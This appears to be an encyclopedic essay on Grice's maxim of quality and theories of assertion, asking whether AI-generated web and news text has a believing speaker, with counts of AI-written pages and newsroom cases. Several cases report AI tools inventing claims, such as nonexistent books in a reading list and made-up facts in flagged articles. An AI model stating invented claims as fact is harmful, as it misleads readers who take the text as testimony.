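# Grice's maxim of quality and machine-generated text: assertion without a believing speaker

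## What the maxim of quality asks of a speaker

The maxim of quality is a rule of conversation that speakers should try to say what is true, and should not say what they believe to be false or have too little evidence for. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) set it out in lectures at Harvard in 1967, as part of a theory of how people convey more than their words literally say. On Grice's account, hearers presume that the speaker is keeping the maxim and interpret what is said accordingly, without first checking each sentence for honesty.

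Grice had conversations between people in mind. A language model, a computer system trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer requests, can write a page of fluent statements, and a person or organisation can publish it unread. Each sentence looks like a claim that someone is making. Yet the page may have no believing speaker, someone who puts the claims forward and holds them to be true, because the publisher has not read them and the model may not have beliefs. Whether a rule about what speakers believe applies to such a page depends on exactly what the rule requires and on its role in Grice's theory.

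### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice observed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversations are seldom a string of unconnected remarks. The speakers share some purpose, even if it is only a casual chat, and at each point that purpose rules some remarks out. Grice's cooperative principle is the resulting expectation that speakers will contribute what their shared purpose calls for at that moment.

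Grice grouped more specific rules, the maxims, into four categories under the cooperative principle. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. Relation has a single maxim, to be relevant. Under Manner, speakers should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. Quality concerns truth. Its general rule is "Try to make your contribution one that is true", and it has two submaxims, one about belief and one about evidence: "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

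These expectations also apply outside conversation. Someone helping to bake a cake who is asked for sugar should not hand over salt, and if asked for a spoon should hand over a real one, not a trick spoon made of rubber. Grice's first explanation of why people assume that others will behave like this, which he called dull, is that people do behave like this. They learned to as children, and telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He wanted a better explanation, on which anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has reason to take part in conversations that are worthwhile only if the participants generally keep to the maxims. He was not certain that he could establish it. Both explanations rely on facts about people, either their upbringing or their interests, so neither automatically applies to sentences that people did not produce.

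Grice uses the maxims to explain implicature, which is what a hearer works out beyond the words by presuming that the speaker is cooperating. Suppose a teacher is asked about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy post, and writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. Irony works through the maxim of quality. When a man whose friend has just betrayed him says "X is a fine friend", his audience can plainly see that he does not believe it, so they look for a related thought that he does believe.

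### An inference with a speaker and without one

Grice's maxims build on his earlier theory of meaning. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) separates two uses of the verb "mean". If certain spots mean measles, the patient has measles. If three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, the bus may still have empty seats, because what the rings mean depends on what the conductor meant by them, and the conductor can make a mistake. Grice proposed that a speaker means something by intending an audience to form a belief, and to form it partly because they recognise that intention. A man who shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being too friendly with Mr Y has not meant anything by it in this sense, since the photograph would have raised the same suspicion if he had left it in the room by accident. A drawing of the scene would raise that suspicion only if Mr X took the man to be informing him and not just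 doodling. By 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice had changed the intended effect. The speaker of a declarative sentence now intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes something, often with the further aim that the hearer come to believe it too.

The theory's best-known example of quality at work is a conversation about a holiday in France. A and B are planning the route, and both know that A would like to see a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. A asks where C lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Grice glosses the exchange in a few lines. Filled out with his general pattern for such inferences, A's reasoning runs like this:

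1. B has said that C lives somewhere in the South of France.
2. That is less than A needs, since A cannot plan a visit to a whole region, and B knows it. On the face of it B has broken the maxim of quantity.
3. B shows no sign of backing out of the conversation, so B is presumably still cooperating.
4. A cooperative speaker would say so little only if saying more meant breaking another maxim. To name a town, B would have to say something without adequate evidence, against the second submaxim of quality.
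5. B would be in that position only if B did not know which town C lives in.
6. B can see that A is able to reason this far, and has done nothing to stop it. So B intends A to conclude that B does not know the town, or is at least willing for A to conclude it.

B never said "I don't know". A got there by presuming that B would not simply make up a town.

Most of this inference fails if there is no B and A reads "C lives somewhere in the South of France" on a page that no one composed or read before it went out. Step 1 holds in part, because the words keep their conventional meaning and A can understand them, though nobody has said anything. Step 2 also holds in part, because the page still contains less than A needs, though nobody knows that it does. From step 3 onwards, the reasoning is about a speaker, and here there is no one who might be cooperating or backing out, who must choose between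 saying too little and saying more than the evidence supports, or whose ignorance explains the vagueness. According to Grice, a hearer making such an inference draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that all of this is available to both participants and that both know it. A solitary reader has the words, the context and the background knowledge, but the maxims and the shared assumption require a second participant.

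If the page was generated from a database, A may still be able to infer from the vague wording that the database lists no town, taking the wording as a sign in the way that spots are a sign of measles. But A needs to know something about how such pages are produced to draw that conclusion, and can't get that knowledge by presuming cooperation.

A could also pretend that there is a B. The linguist Christine Gunlogson points out in *De-Maxim-izing Quality* that readers easily find implicatures in novels. In one crime novel, a character proposes a beer, another answers "I got practice", and everyone understands a refusal, although both men are fictional. A reader can run all six steps on an imaginary B in the same way, but the conclusion that the imaginary B does not know the town would be of little help in planning a trip.

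### Why quality comes before the other maxims

Grice doubted from the start that quality belonged on a list with the other maxims. People judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who says what he believes to be false, and Grice suspected that the other maxims begin to work only once hearers assume that this one holds. He kept it on the list for convenience. Some two decades later, as Gunlogson relates, this no longer satisfied him, and quality seemed to him to mark the difference between making a contribution and failing to make one: "False information is not an inferior kind of information; it just is not information."

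Gunlogson adds a variant of the French example. Alice asks where Corinne lives, and Bob, who knows only the region, replies "In Cannes". The answer is relevant, short and as detailed as Alice could want, but it is uncooperative, even if Corinne happens to live there. When a speaker cannot be both fully informative and well grounded, cooperation always requires giving up the information, and Gunlogson finds no counterexample. She also observes that quality is the only maxim a speaker can sensibly break in secret. Anyone can see that a remark is rambling or irrelevant, but the speaker has privileged access to whether they believe it. Readers of a machine-generated page can therefore see that it satisfies quantity, relation and manner, but they have to take quality on trust, and quality may not apply at all if there is no speaker to believe what the page says.

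The philosopher Matthew Benton, in *Gricean Quality*, turns Grice's doubt into an argument. If the audience does not presume that the speaker is respecting quality, the other maxims do not operate, and without them neither does the cooperative principle. Benton concludes that the principle depends on quality, and that Grice's original scheme, which derives the maxims from the principle, has the order wrong. To support the first premise, he imagines a juror, Martin, who announces that the defendant was innocent. When Jane asks what makes him think so, Martin says that he doesn't believe it, then repeats that the man was innocent. Jane no longer knows what to do with anything Martin says, so it hardly matters to her whether he has been relevant or brief enough.

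A counterexample forced Benton to refine the premise. A science teacher tells her class that electrons behave according to the Bohr model, in which they circle the nucleus like planets. She knows that physicists have abandoned the model, but her pupils need it as a stepping stone. The lesson works even though she is not respecting quality. Benton replies that the pupils presume she is respecting it, and that their presumption keeps the other maxims in operation. This is a good reply, but an uncomfortable one, because if the hearer's presumption is enough, the other maxims will operate whether or not it is true. Someone who takes a generated page for the work of an honest author will find implicatures in it as easily as in a letter from a friend, and reading the page may not reveal the mistake.

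Benton accepts a more modest version of Grice's late remark, that someone who only pretends to meet the demands of quality is thereby not cooperating. Taken literally, the remark would mean that a false claim is no contribution at all, and so could not break a rule about contributions.

### Moore's paradox

The standard evidence for how closely saying something ties a speaker to believing it is a puzzle that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised in the 1940s. John N. Williams quotes Moore's example in *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion* (1996): "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did." Saying this would be absurd, but it is not a contradiction. The two halves could both be true, since people forget outings. It is also perfectly normal to say of someone else that she went to the pictures but doesn't believe that she did. The absurdity arises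 when speakers assert something and, in the same sentence, deny believing it themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* cites Moore's paradox as a reason to think that the tie between belief and assertion, the act of putting a claim forward as true, is more than statistical. If the two were only strongly correlated, Moore's sentence would report something unusual, like snow in May, but would not sound self-defeating.

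Moore thought it absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it" because a speaker who asserts something implies that he believes it, so the second half of the sentence clashes with what the first half implies. Clayton Littlejohn, in *Moore's Paradox and Assertion*, finds this explanation incomplete. Moore left it unclear why assertion carries this implication, and his explanation does not cover someone who silently believes the whole sentence, which would be just as absurd as saying it.

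Grice denied that the belief implied by an assertion is an implicature generated by the maxim of quality. To suppose that a speaker believes what he says is just to suppose that he is observing the first submaxim, and no further conclusion follows that would count as an implicature. Gunlogson supports this with a test based on the fact that speakers can cancel implicatures. In "Most of the students were there, in fact they all were", the second clause cancels the suggestion that some stayed away. Adding "but I don't believe it" to an assertion undermines the assertion itself instead of cancelling an implicature. Grice preferred to say that the speaker has expressed the belief, or at least purported to.

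That qualification allows for liars. An assertion is sincere when the speaker believes what it states, whether or not it is true, and Williams explains how an insincere assertion can still express a belief. Anyone who asserts something gives the hearer some justification for thinking that the speaker is sincerely telling the truth. A successful liar does this too, and so expresses a belief he does not have. Moore's sentence gives no usable justification, because to think that the speaker was sincerely telling the truth, the hearer would have to think that he both has the belief and lacks it. On this account, expressing a belief does not require having it, but does require a party to whom the hearer could reasonably attribute it.

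### Disbelief, belief and knowledge

Benton points out that Grice's submaxims of quality, taken literally, forbid speakers to say what they believe is false but do not require them to believe what they say. A speaker who has some evidence for a claim and considers it adequate, but still suspends judgement, could assert the claim without breaking either submaxim. The literal wording does not require truth either, since the general rule only requires speakers to try to say what is true. Benton thinks this is far too weak to explain what hearers expect. On a more generous reading, speakers may assert a claim only if it is true, they believe it and they have adequate evidence for it. That is already close to knowledge, and Benton argues that the maxim requires knowledge.

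Much of the argument comes from Grice's own material. In the French example, Grice concludes that B "does not know" the town, though he could have named a weaker failing. "I don't know" is a helpful reply to a question, which would be odd if people could properly answer with less than knowledge. In everyday conversation, "Is the shop open?" and "Do you know whether the shop is open?" amount to the same request, whereas "Do you have any idea whether it's open?" invites a looser answer. None of this is conclusive. Benton grants that the French example also fits weaker standards, and reports a referee's suggestion that "doesn't know" may just be shorter than the alternatives. He replies that Grice chose his words with unusual care.

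The two readings give opposite results for a source that has no beliefs. On the literal wording, such a source cannot break the first submaxim, because it never says anything it believes to be false. A hearer therefore learns nothing from the fact that it keeps the rule. When a person keeps the rule, the hearer does learn something, because the person could have broken it and has instead left out whatever they disbelieve. Philosophers usually take knowing something to involve believing it, so on Benton's reading, which requires knowledge, a source without beliefs breaks the rule with every sentence, including the true ones. On either reading, the rule cannot help a hearer tell the source's good sentences from its bad ones.

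To see the differences, suppose four sources each produce the false sentence "The last ferry leaves at nine", when the last ferry leaves at eight. The liar knows it leaves at eight. The honest person read the timetable in the morning, before the ferry company changed it at noon. The guesser doesn't know the time but states a likely-sounding hour as fact. The fourth source is a program that strings together probable words and, by assumption, has no beliefs.

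| Source of the false sentence | First submaxim, taken literally | Second submaxim | Rule of saying only what one knows, as Benton reads quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Breaks it | Breaks it, having evidence for eight and none for nine | Breaks it |
| Honest person in error | Keeps it | Keeps it, if a printed timetable is adequate evidence | Breaks it, though nobody would blame them |
| Guesser | Keeps it, having no belief either way | Breaks it | Breaks it |
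| Program with no beliefs | Cannot break it | Depends on what counts as having evidence | Breaks it, and would with a true sentence too |

The guesser's row is open to dispute. Gunlogson takes quality to require belief, so she says that Bob's guess about Cannes fails on both belief and evidence. On the literal wording, he breaks only the second submaxim, which concerns evidence. Habitual guessing without caring whether the guesses are true is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

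The hardest case to judge is the program under the second submaxim, because the answer depends on what counts as having evidence. If having evidence means being a thinker who can weigh it, the program never has any and breaks the submaxim every time. If it is enough that the program's output depends reliably on accurate timetables, then some of its sentences have adequate support and others do not, and the submaxim can still be used to tell them apart. The first submaxim cannot be reinterpreted this way because it concerns what the speaker believes.

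### Three accounts of assertion

All four sources produce what looks like an assertion. Whether the program has made one depends on what assertion is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main answers, three of which matter most for a text that may have no believing speaker.

On the oldest account of assertion, to assert is to express a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the idea back at least to Kant, and gives a modern version from Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, in which a speaker expresses a belief by intending the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker has it. This covers liars, who intend exactly that. It applies less well to a politician who repeats a denial without any hope of convincing anyone. Others say more loosely that the asserter represents himself as believing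 the claim, but an actor on stage does this too, in one sense, and the audience knows not to attribute the belief to the actor. On Bach and Harnish's version, a program with neither beliefs nor intentions does not assert anything.

A second family of theories defines assertion by a rule. Timothy Williamson proposed the best-known one, that a speaker should assert only what they know. On this view, an utterance is an assertion because the speaker is subject to the rule, so someone who breaks it has still asserted. The rule explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds as bad as Moore's sentence. It also explains why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket has lost when the only evidence is the long odds. Critics reply that the rule is too strict. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock at the minute it happens to be right does not know the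 time but seems entitled to state it.

Jennifer Lackey's objection is closer to the case of machine-written text. In her example, Stella, a creationist teacher, recognises that the evidence favours evolution and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, but it still seems the right thing for her to say. Lackey concludes that an assertion needs to be reasonable to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it.

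Experiments have not settled which rule people apply to assertions. John Turri asked participants whether Maria should tell a guest that she owns a 1990 Rolex when her inventory wrongly lists one. Most said no, as a rule requiring truth or knowledge predicts. Markus Kneer later asked, among other things, whether speakers in such cases are permitted to make the claim, and large majorities accepted false statements that the speaker had good reason to believe. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann attribute the conflict to the word "should", which can refer to what would serve Maria's aims as well as to what she is obliged to do. When they made clear that the question was about obligation, the answers favoured a rule requiring justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the balance of evidence now leans towards that rule, but further studies will have to decide. If that rule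 is right, a speaker's belief matters less to proper assertion than Moore's paradox suggests, though Stella's case still includes a person who weighed the evidence and chose what to say.

The third family of accounts explains assertion by the commitment a speaker takes on. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that an asserter becomes liable to social or moral penalties if the claim turns out false and he has no good excuse. For Robert Brandom, an assertion obliges the speaker to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and entitles hearers to claim whatever follows from it. In John MacFarlane's version, a speaker who doesn't defend the claim must either pass the challenge on to another asserter whose word he relied on or withdraw the claim. A liar takes on this commitment as fully as an honest person does, because it doesn't depend on belief. It does require someone whom others can challenge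 and who can answer or retract, but that need not be whoever composed the sentence.

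## How much published text is machine-written, and who stands behind it

Researchers have counted published pages whose wording looks machine-written. Their counts give an idea of how many pages lack a believing speaker, though that is a different quantity and nobody has counted it.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made one such count for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month, and drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text of all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a detector that uses patterns of vocabulary and sentence structure typical of AI writing to score each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so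 their total includes pages that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited.

In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Many pages in the sample are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages dated after that release, the share was 35%. Pew Research Center warns that its software could read a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and that these are not a random selection. It also notes that Dolezal and colleagues found the same share, 35%, for newly published websites using a different method.

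The rate varied by type of site. In samples from 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which belong mostly to American universities and government bodies. The .edu and .gov figures are hard to tell from noise, because the detector also flagged about 1% of all pages in 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, and the .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669.

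### Why another count found half

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a much higher estimate, with 49.9% of articles published online in the first quarter of 2026 primarily AI-generated. The estimated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite is an online marketing firm, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It has published its method and its detectors' results but not the articles' URLs, so outsiders cannot recheck the texts.

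Most of the difference from Pew's 10% comes from the sampling. Pew sampled pages that were on the web at the time, old or new. Graphite also drew on Common Crawl, but kept only articles and listicles that had a publication date and at least 100 words. Companies publish such pages in bulk to attract search traffic, and a model makes them very cheap to write. Even Pew's 35% covers all pages dated since November 2022, including the months when few people had tried a chatbot, whereas Graphite's half covers a single recent quarter.

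Pew counted pages with a fairly modest amount of apparent AI writing. Graphite averaged three detectors, and for two of them it counted an article only if the AI portion was larger than the human one. The gap between their figures would probably have been wider if both had used the same rule. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* adds that people now use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, which makes any line between "AI" and "human" articles less clear than a chart suggests.

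The share for newspapers is closer to Pew's overall figure. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had put online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, a little over half as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. This difference matters for sincerity because opinion pieces are where readers most expect the author to believe what the text says. Two of the study's authors developed Pangram, and all three counts rely at least partly on that company's detectors, so they are not fully independent.

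### What a detector can show

A detector estimates how a text's wording came about, and does so better for large collections than for single pages. Pew also ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both versions class most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. If the two versions flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged less than two-thirds of the pages flagged by the other.

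Estimates of false alarms also vary widely. Russell and colleagues cite Pangram's own figure of about one news article in 100,000 and an outside test that found eight in 10,000. Graphite tried the detector on web articles dated before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged nearly two in 100, though site owners may have rewritten some of those articles since.

Even a perfect detector could not show whether anyone believes a text. A surgeon who dictates an account of an operation and has a model turn it into prose may believe every sentence that the detector flags. The detector would not flag a denial that a press officer typed herself, even if she knew it was false. Pew's 10% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of pages without a believing speaker.

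It is also unknown how many of the flagged pages somebody checked and how many nobody read. Russell and colleagues say they cannot infer what AI contributed to the articles labelled as mixtures, and Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that people had edited. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled as AI-generated, which is indirect evidence that in many cases nobody had compared the text with the facts.

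### Five routes from model to page

Suppose a local website publishes the sentence "The last ferry leaves at nine", and a language model chose the words. Who believes the sentence depends on what people did before publishing it, leaving aside whether the model believes anything.

| Route | What people did | Who believes that the last ferry leaves at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Published unread | Set up a program that generates pages and posts them | Nobody |
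| Skimmed and approved | An editor glanced over the generated page and published it | Perhaps the editor, who may think the page broadly right without having any view about the ferry |
| Checked claim by claim | An editor compared the generated page with the timetable | The editor |
| Own draft reworded | A resident wrote the page and asked a model to improve the wording | The resident, if the new wording still makes the same claim |
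| Dictation tidied up | A resident talked about the ferries, and a model turned the recording into an article | The resident, if they said so, or if they read the model's addition and agreed with it |

A reader usually sees only the finished page, which may look the same in all five cases.

### Text that nobody may have read

We News, a website that covers more than 100 Canadian cities, publishes under the names of invented journalists, including "Geneviève Tremblay", its Quebec correspondent, and "Gordon Halloway", its editor-in-chief. The site labels their profiles as AI-generated. The Canadian Press reported in *Byline or bot?* (2026) that reporters who tried to question these personas through the site's chat got error messages, and that an email to the site's contact address bounced. A detection company classed just over 200 of Tremblay's articles as AI-generated, and its chief executive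 said they were rewritten versions of stories from established outlets such as the CBC and the *Montreal Gazette*. Whoever set up the site may read some of what it publishes, but nobody has come forward to say they do.

A rewritten story once had a believing speaker, the original reporter, but that reporter's belief may not carry over to the copy. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, quotes an example that the trade publication Press Gazette found. A site called London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield that was to become apartments for seniors. It appeared to have taken the story from a Connecticut newspaper, *Greenwich Time*, which was writing about Enfield, Connecticut, not the borough in north London. The American reporter presumably believed the story. But on a London news site, "Enfield" means the London borough, and quite possibly nobody believed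 the resulting claim before a reader did.

Established newspapers have also printed text their editors had not read. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps, includes a 2025 summer reading list that recommended nonexistent books. A freelancer had made the list with an AI agent for a syndication company, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* admitted printing it "without review from our editorial team".

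Invented bylines can also hide a real person. In September 2026, Canadian outlets took down articles by "Daniel Robson" after learning that he did not seem to exist. An editor at the news site Türkiye Today had asked Les Perreaux, who edits the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, to vouch for Robson, and mentioned that Robson had refused a video call. Perreaux saw signs of AI in Robson's material, but told The Canadian Press that the deception mattered more because "there was a human behind this, pretending to be someone he's not". Türkiye Today concluded that the persona seemed intended to attack Moroccan dissidents. If Perreaux is right, someone believed or disbelieved what the articles said, and Grice's first submaxim applied to that person as to any other writer. We News is more honest about its bylines, but may have no speaker to whom the submaxim could apply.

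### Approving and checking

On 8 October 2026 the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under one reporter's name. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimates that the reporter produces 20,000 words a day, on subjects from the stock market to the best dog breeds for children, and says that most of it is rewritten from other sources. The site gives no biography or email address for the reporter. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, reports that a detector classed two of the articles as entirely AI-generated and another as mostly AI-generated. Hobson cautions that detectors cannot establish how an article was written, and that the number of articles is little indication of their accuracy.

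At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the reporter could have read all 20,000 words in less than an hour and a half. Checking everything would have been much harder, because 52 articles in an eight-hour day leave about nine minutes each to find a source, generate the text, read it and verify it.

Speakers normally say something because they already believe it. Someone who approves a text after the fact, without having written it, can also believe it, but may do so only because they read it. For example, an editor might read in a model's draft that the last ferry leaves at nine, find that plausible and publish it. The editor believes the sentence, and so follows Grice's first submaxim, which is not to say what one believes to be false. Whether the editor also follows the second, which requires adequate evidence, depends on how reliable the model is about ferry times, and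 the editor may not know that.

Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine *Fortune*, works somewhere between approving and checking. He uses AI to gather quotations and statistics and to synthesise documents such as surveys and research notes. In Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he describes himself as "the last human judgment on every single word". He says he moves between documents at "hyper-speed" to check the numbers and quotations, and admits that his brain sometimes gets a little tired. His boss has said that most of the stories are at least 50% him. That may be a fair description of the writing, but the figure doesn't measure his belief, since he could believe all of an article whose words are half his, or miss a false sentence in one he wrote almost entirely himself.

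Even careful editing can leave facts unchecked. Tobitt's list includes an early experiment by the technology site CNET, which published 77 short financial explainers written with an AI tool. Editors outlined the stories, expanded and edited the drafts, and presumably believed what they approved. After someone pointed out errors in one story, CNET audited the whole batch and issued corrections on 41, most of them minor.

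The newsroom of Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer* checks its machine-written articles before publishing them. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters gather the information and give their notes to a specialist, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. The specialist and the reporter then both verify the article, especially the quotations, which the model is most likely to get wrong. The editor in charge says that errors come up but none has been published. The reporter usually believes the facts before the model writes anything, and checks afterwards that the article still states them. Of the five routes, this one is closest to ordinary reporting, even though a detector might flag every paragraph.

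Readers cannot reliably judge from the byline how much checking took place. In Cleveland, the reporter's name normally appears alone, but it appears alongside "Advance Local Express Desk" if the reporter did little more than forward a press release. At the McClatchy newspapers, editors can use an AI tool to produce shorter or longer versions of a story. Gizmodo's Mike Pearl, citing a report in TheWrap, says some McClatchy journalists have had to accept partial bylines on articles the tool wrote. These journalists may believe everything in the original story without ever having endorsed the new version.

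### A person's ideas in a model's words

A sincere writer who drafts an article and then asks a model for improvements already believes the article's claims. In *An Update On How I Use AI To Help With Techdirt*, Masnick (2026) describes a cautious version of this practice. He writes his articles himself, asks a tool trained on his style how to improve them, and ignores the bad advice. The provost of Dartmouth College defended his use of AI in similar terms after Pangram flagged his opinion pieces and academic articles. He told the student newspaper that AI made his writing more efficient but was no substitute for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship" (The Dartmouth, *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*, 2026). If that is right, the flagged work has a speaker who believes its claims.

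The risk is that the model adds something the writer doesn't notice. A freelancer reviewing a novel for the *New York Times* used an AI tool on his own draft, and the tool inserted material from a *Guardian* review of the same book. He told the *Times* he hadn't spotted it. He may well have agreed with the borrowed judgements, but he published them without knowing they were someone else's. The *Times* stopped working with him.

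In dictation, a person supplies the ideas but the model does more of the work. Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news company Axios, talks to the Claude model while hiking with a loaded pack. VandeHei (2026), in *Writing with AI*, explains that the model takes notes, picks out his best phrases and challenges his assumptions before it drafts a column. He calls one such column a hybrid of his own thinking and phrases with the model's editing. He can stand behind an argument he adopted in response to the model's challenges, just as people often come to believe what a colleague has talked them into. The technology reporter Alex Heath also speaks his ideas aloud and lets a model write the first draft, according to Wired's *Meet the Tech Reporters Using AI*. His model has access to his email, calendar and notes, so a draft could include details he never mentioned. He could stand behind those details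 only after reading them.

Both men take part in the process and see the result. The Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre had no chance to do either. Tobitt reports that the *New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of his views as a quotation from him, though he had not said those words. The summary might have been accurate, in which case Poilievre believed the statement attributed to him, but he had not asserted it there.

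### A disputed essay

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell how a text was produced, or whether a model was involved at all. On 25 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted results from the AI detector Pangram, which classed more than 70% of the essay as AI-generated. Harrison Dupré (2026) got the same result in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*. Several of Alpert's other articles from 2026 scored above 90%, while his pieces from the 2010s were classed as entirely human-written.

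Alpert denies using AI to write any of them. He says that he wrote the essay himself, that it went through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors, and that his style has changed over the years. He acknowledges only that he occasionally accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. The *Times*, which since May has forbidden contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment. The allegation remains unresolved. The difference between his older and newer articles is some evidence for it, but the flags on the newer ones are not independent evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags his current style could do so every time.

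Even if the detector were right about the wording, Alpert could believe everything in the essay. He says it reflects his own ideas and clinical experience, and that he has been writing and speaking about many of these ideas for years. A model's involvement would break the newspaper's rules, but it would not show that he was insincere. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in August that the *Wall Street Journal* does let opinion authors use AI in the writing process without disclosing it.

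## The view that no one is speaking

Many articles on We News may have been published without anyone reading them first. On one view, such pages contain no assertions at all. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give an extreme example of words without a speaker, in which ants crawling over sand happen to spell out "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad". The sentence is true and anyone can read it, but nobody has said it, so a passer-by who believes it is not taking anyone's word for it.

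A language model is not much like the ants, which produced a true sentence by accident. A model trained to answer questions names most capital cities correctly, and it may have belief-like internal states that track whether a claim is true and guide what the model does. Anyone who thinks that its text has no speaker needs to explain what else is missing. Defenders of the view have given four main answers: a mind that readers can engage with, something to lose by being wrong, respect for the hearer, and moral responsibility.

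We can test which of these answers depend on the failings of early chatbots by looking at an agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. Agents of 2026 routinely look things up and answer questions about their work. Suppose one runs a website about an island. It finds the ferry company's timetable, writes "The last ferry leaves at eight", and publishes the page before any person has read it. When readers email to ask how it knows, it replies. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the agent believes the sentence.

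### The mind behind the words

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, TsviBT (2025) argues that what readers should make of a text, and how they should deal with the person who published it, depend on the process that produced it. TsviBT is replying to an argument that the origin of a text cannot matter. According to that argument, two people might arrive at identical texts by different routes, and since readers see only the text, both versions should affect them in the same way.

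The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related point about emails and journal submissions in his field. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports that he thinks a text's being written by an expert is itself evidence that the view in it deserves attention. Nobody has time to assess every argument from scratch, so readers use the author's effort to decide which ones to consider. The same words from a model are weaker evidence that the view deserves attention.

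TsviBT's essay is mainly about testimony, or how people gain knowledge from what others tell them. People who testify stake their reputation. Their readers remember who was right about what, and may come to trust one acquaintance on mathematics and another on how to handle a quarrel. A writer who turns out to be wrong can admit the mistake, but cannot fairly say afterwards that the text was only model output and nobody should have taken it seriously.

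Readers also need to be able to ask questions. Suppose David wants to shut Alice out of a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one accuser, and he may find that out only by asking each of them how they know. TsviBT thinks generated text is full of claims that nobody can trace to a witness and readers easily mistake for common knowledge. TsviBT also finds that people usually admit when they don't know the answer to a specialised question, whereas models often produce a vague or false summary.

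Beyond particular facts, TsviBT wants to see how the writer thinks. Even a literally false sentence can be valuable if someone wrote it while struggling to express a new idea, because a reader may be able to work out what the writer meant. A model's smooth rewording removes the traces of the writer's thinking. TsviBT concludes that a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

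TsviBT had written in the essay that no mind behind the text was investigating, correcting itself or gaining new information. One commenter replied that GPT-5 writes code and corrects itself when given a hard enough scientific problem, and that it can look up information on obscure topics. According to the commenter, it had failed only to learn permanently from the exchange. TsviBT answered that the relevant kind of investigation ends in new concepts. This defends the claim by greatly narrowing it. A reporter who checks a ferry timetable creates no new concepts either, and nobody doubts that the reporter's article is testimony.

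Another commenter objected that most texts are about the world, and that readers often care much more about whether a text fits the world than about whether a human-like mind produced it. This commenter still wanted to know what the model had contributed. A third argued that how much a text's origin matters depends on the text. A 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about repeating a simple arithmetic rule, would be just as valuable if a model had produced it. But Vietnam veterans' accounts of how human rights abuses happened would be worthless if a model had made them up, however convincing they seemed.

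The same commenter applied this test to a published essay that a LessWrong user called Buck had written with a Claude model's help. It included the statement that Buck had spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, which could not be true of a model. But Buck then shared his original draft, which already contained the statement word for word, so it was his own testimony.

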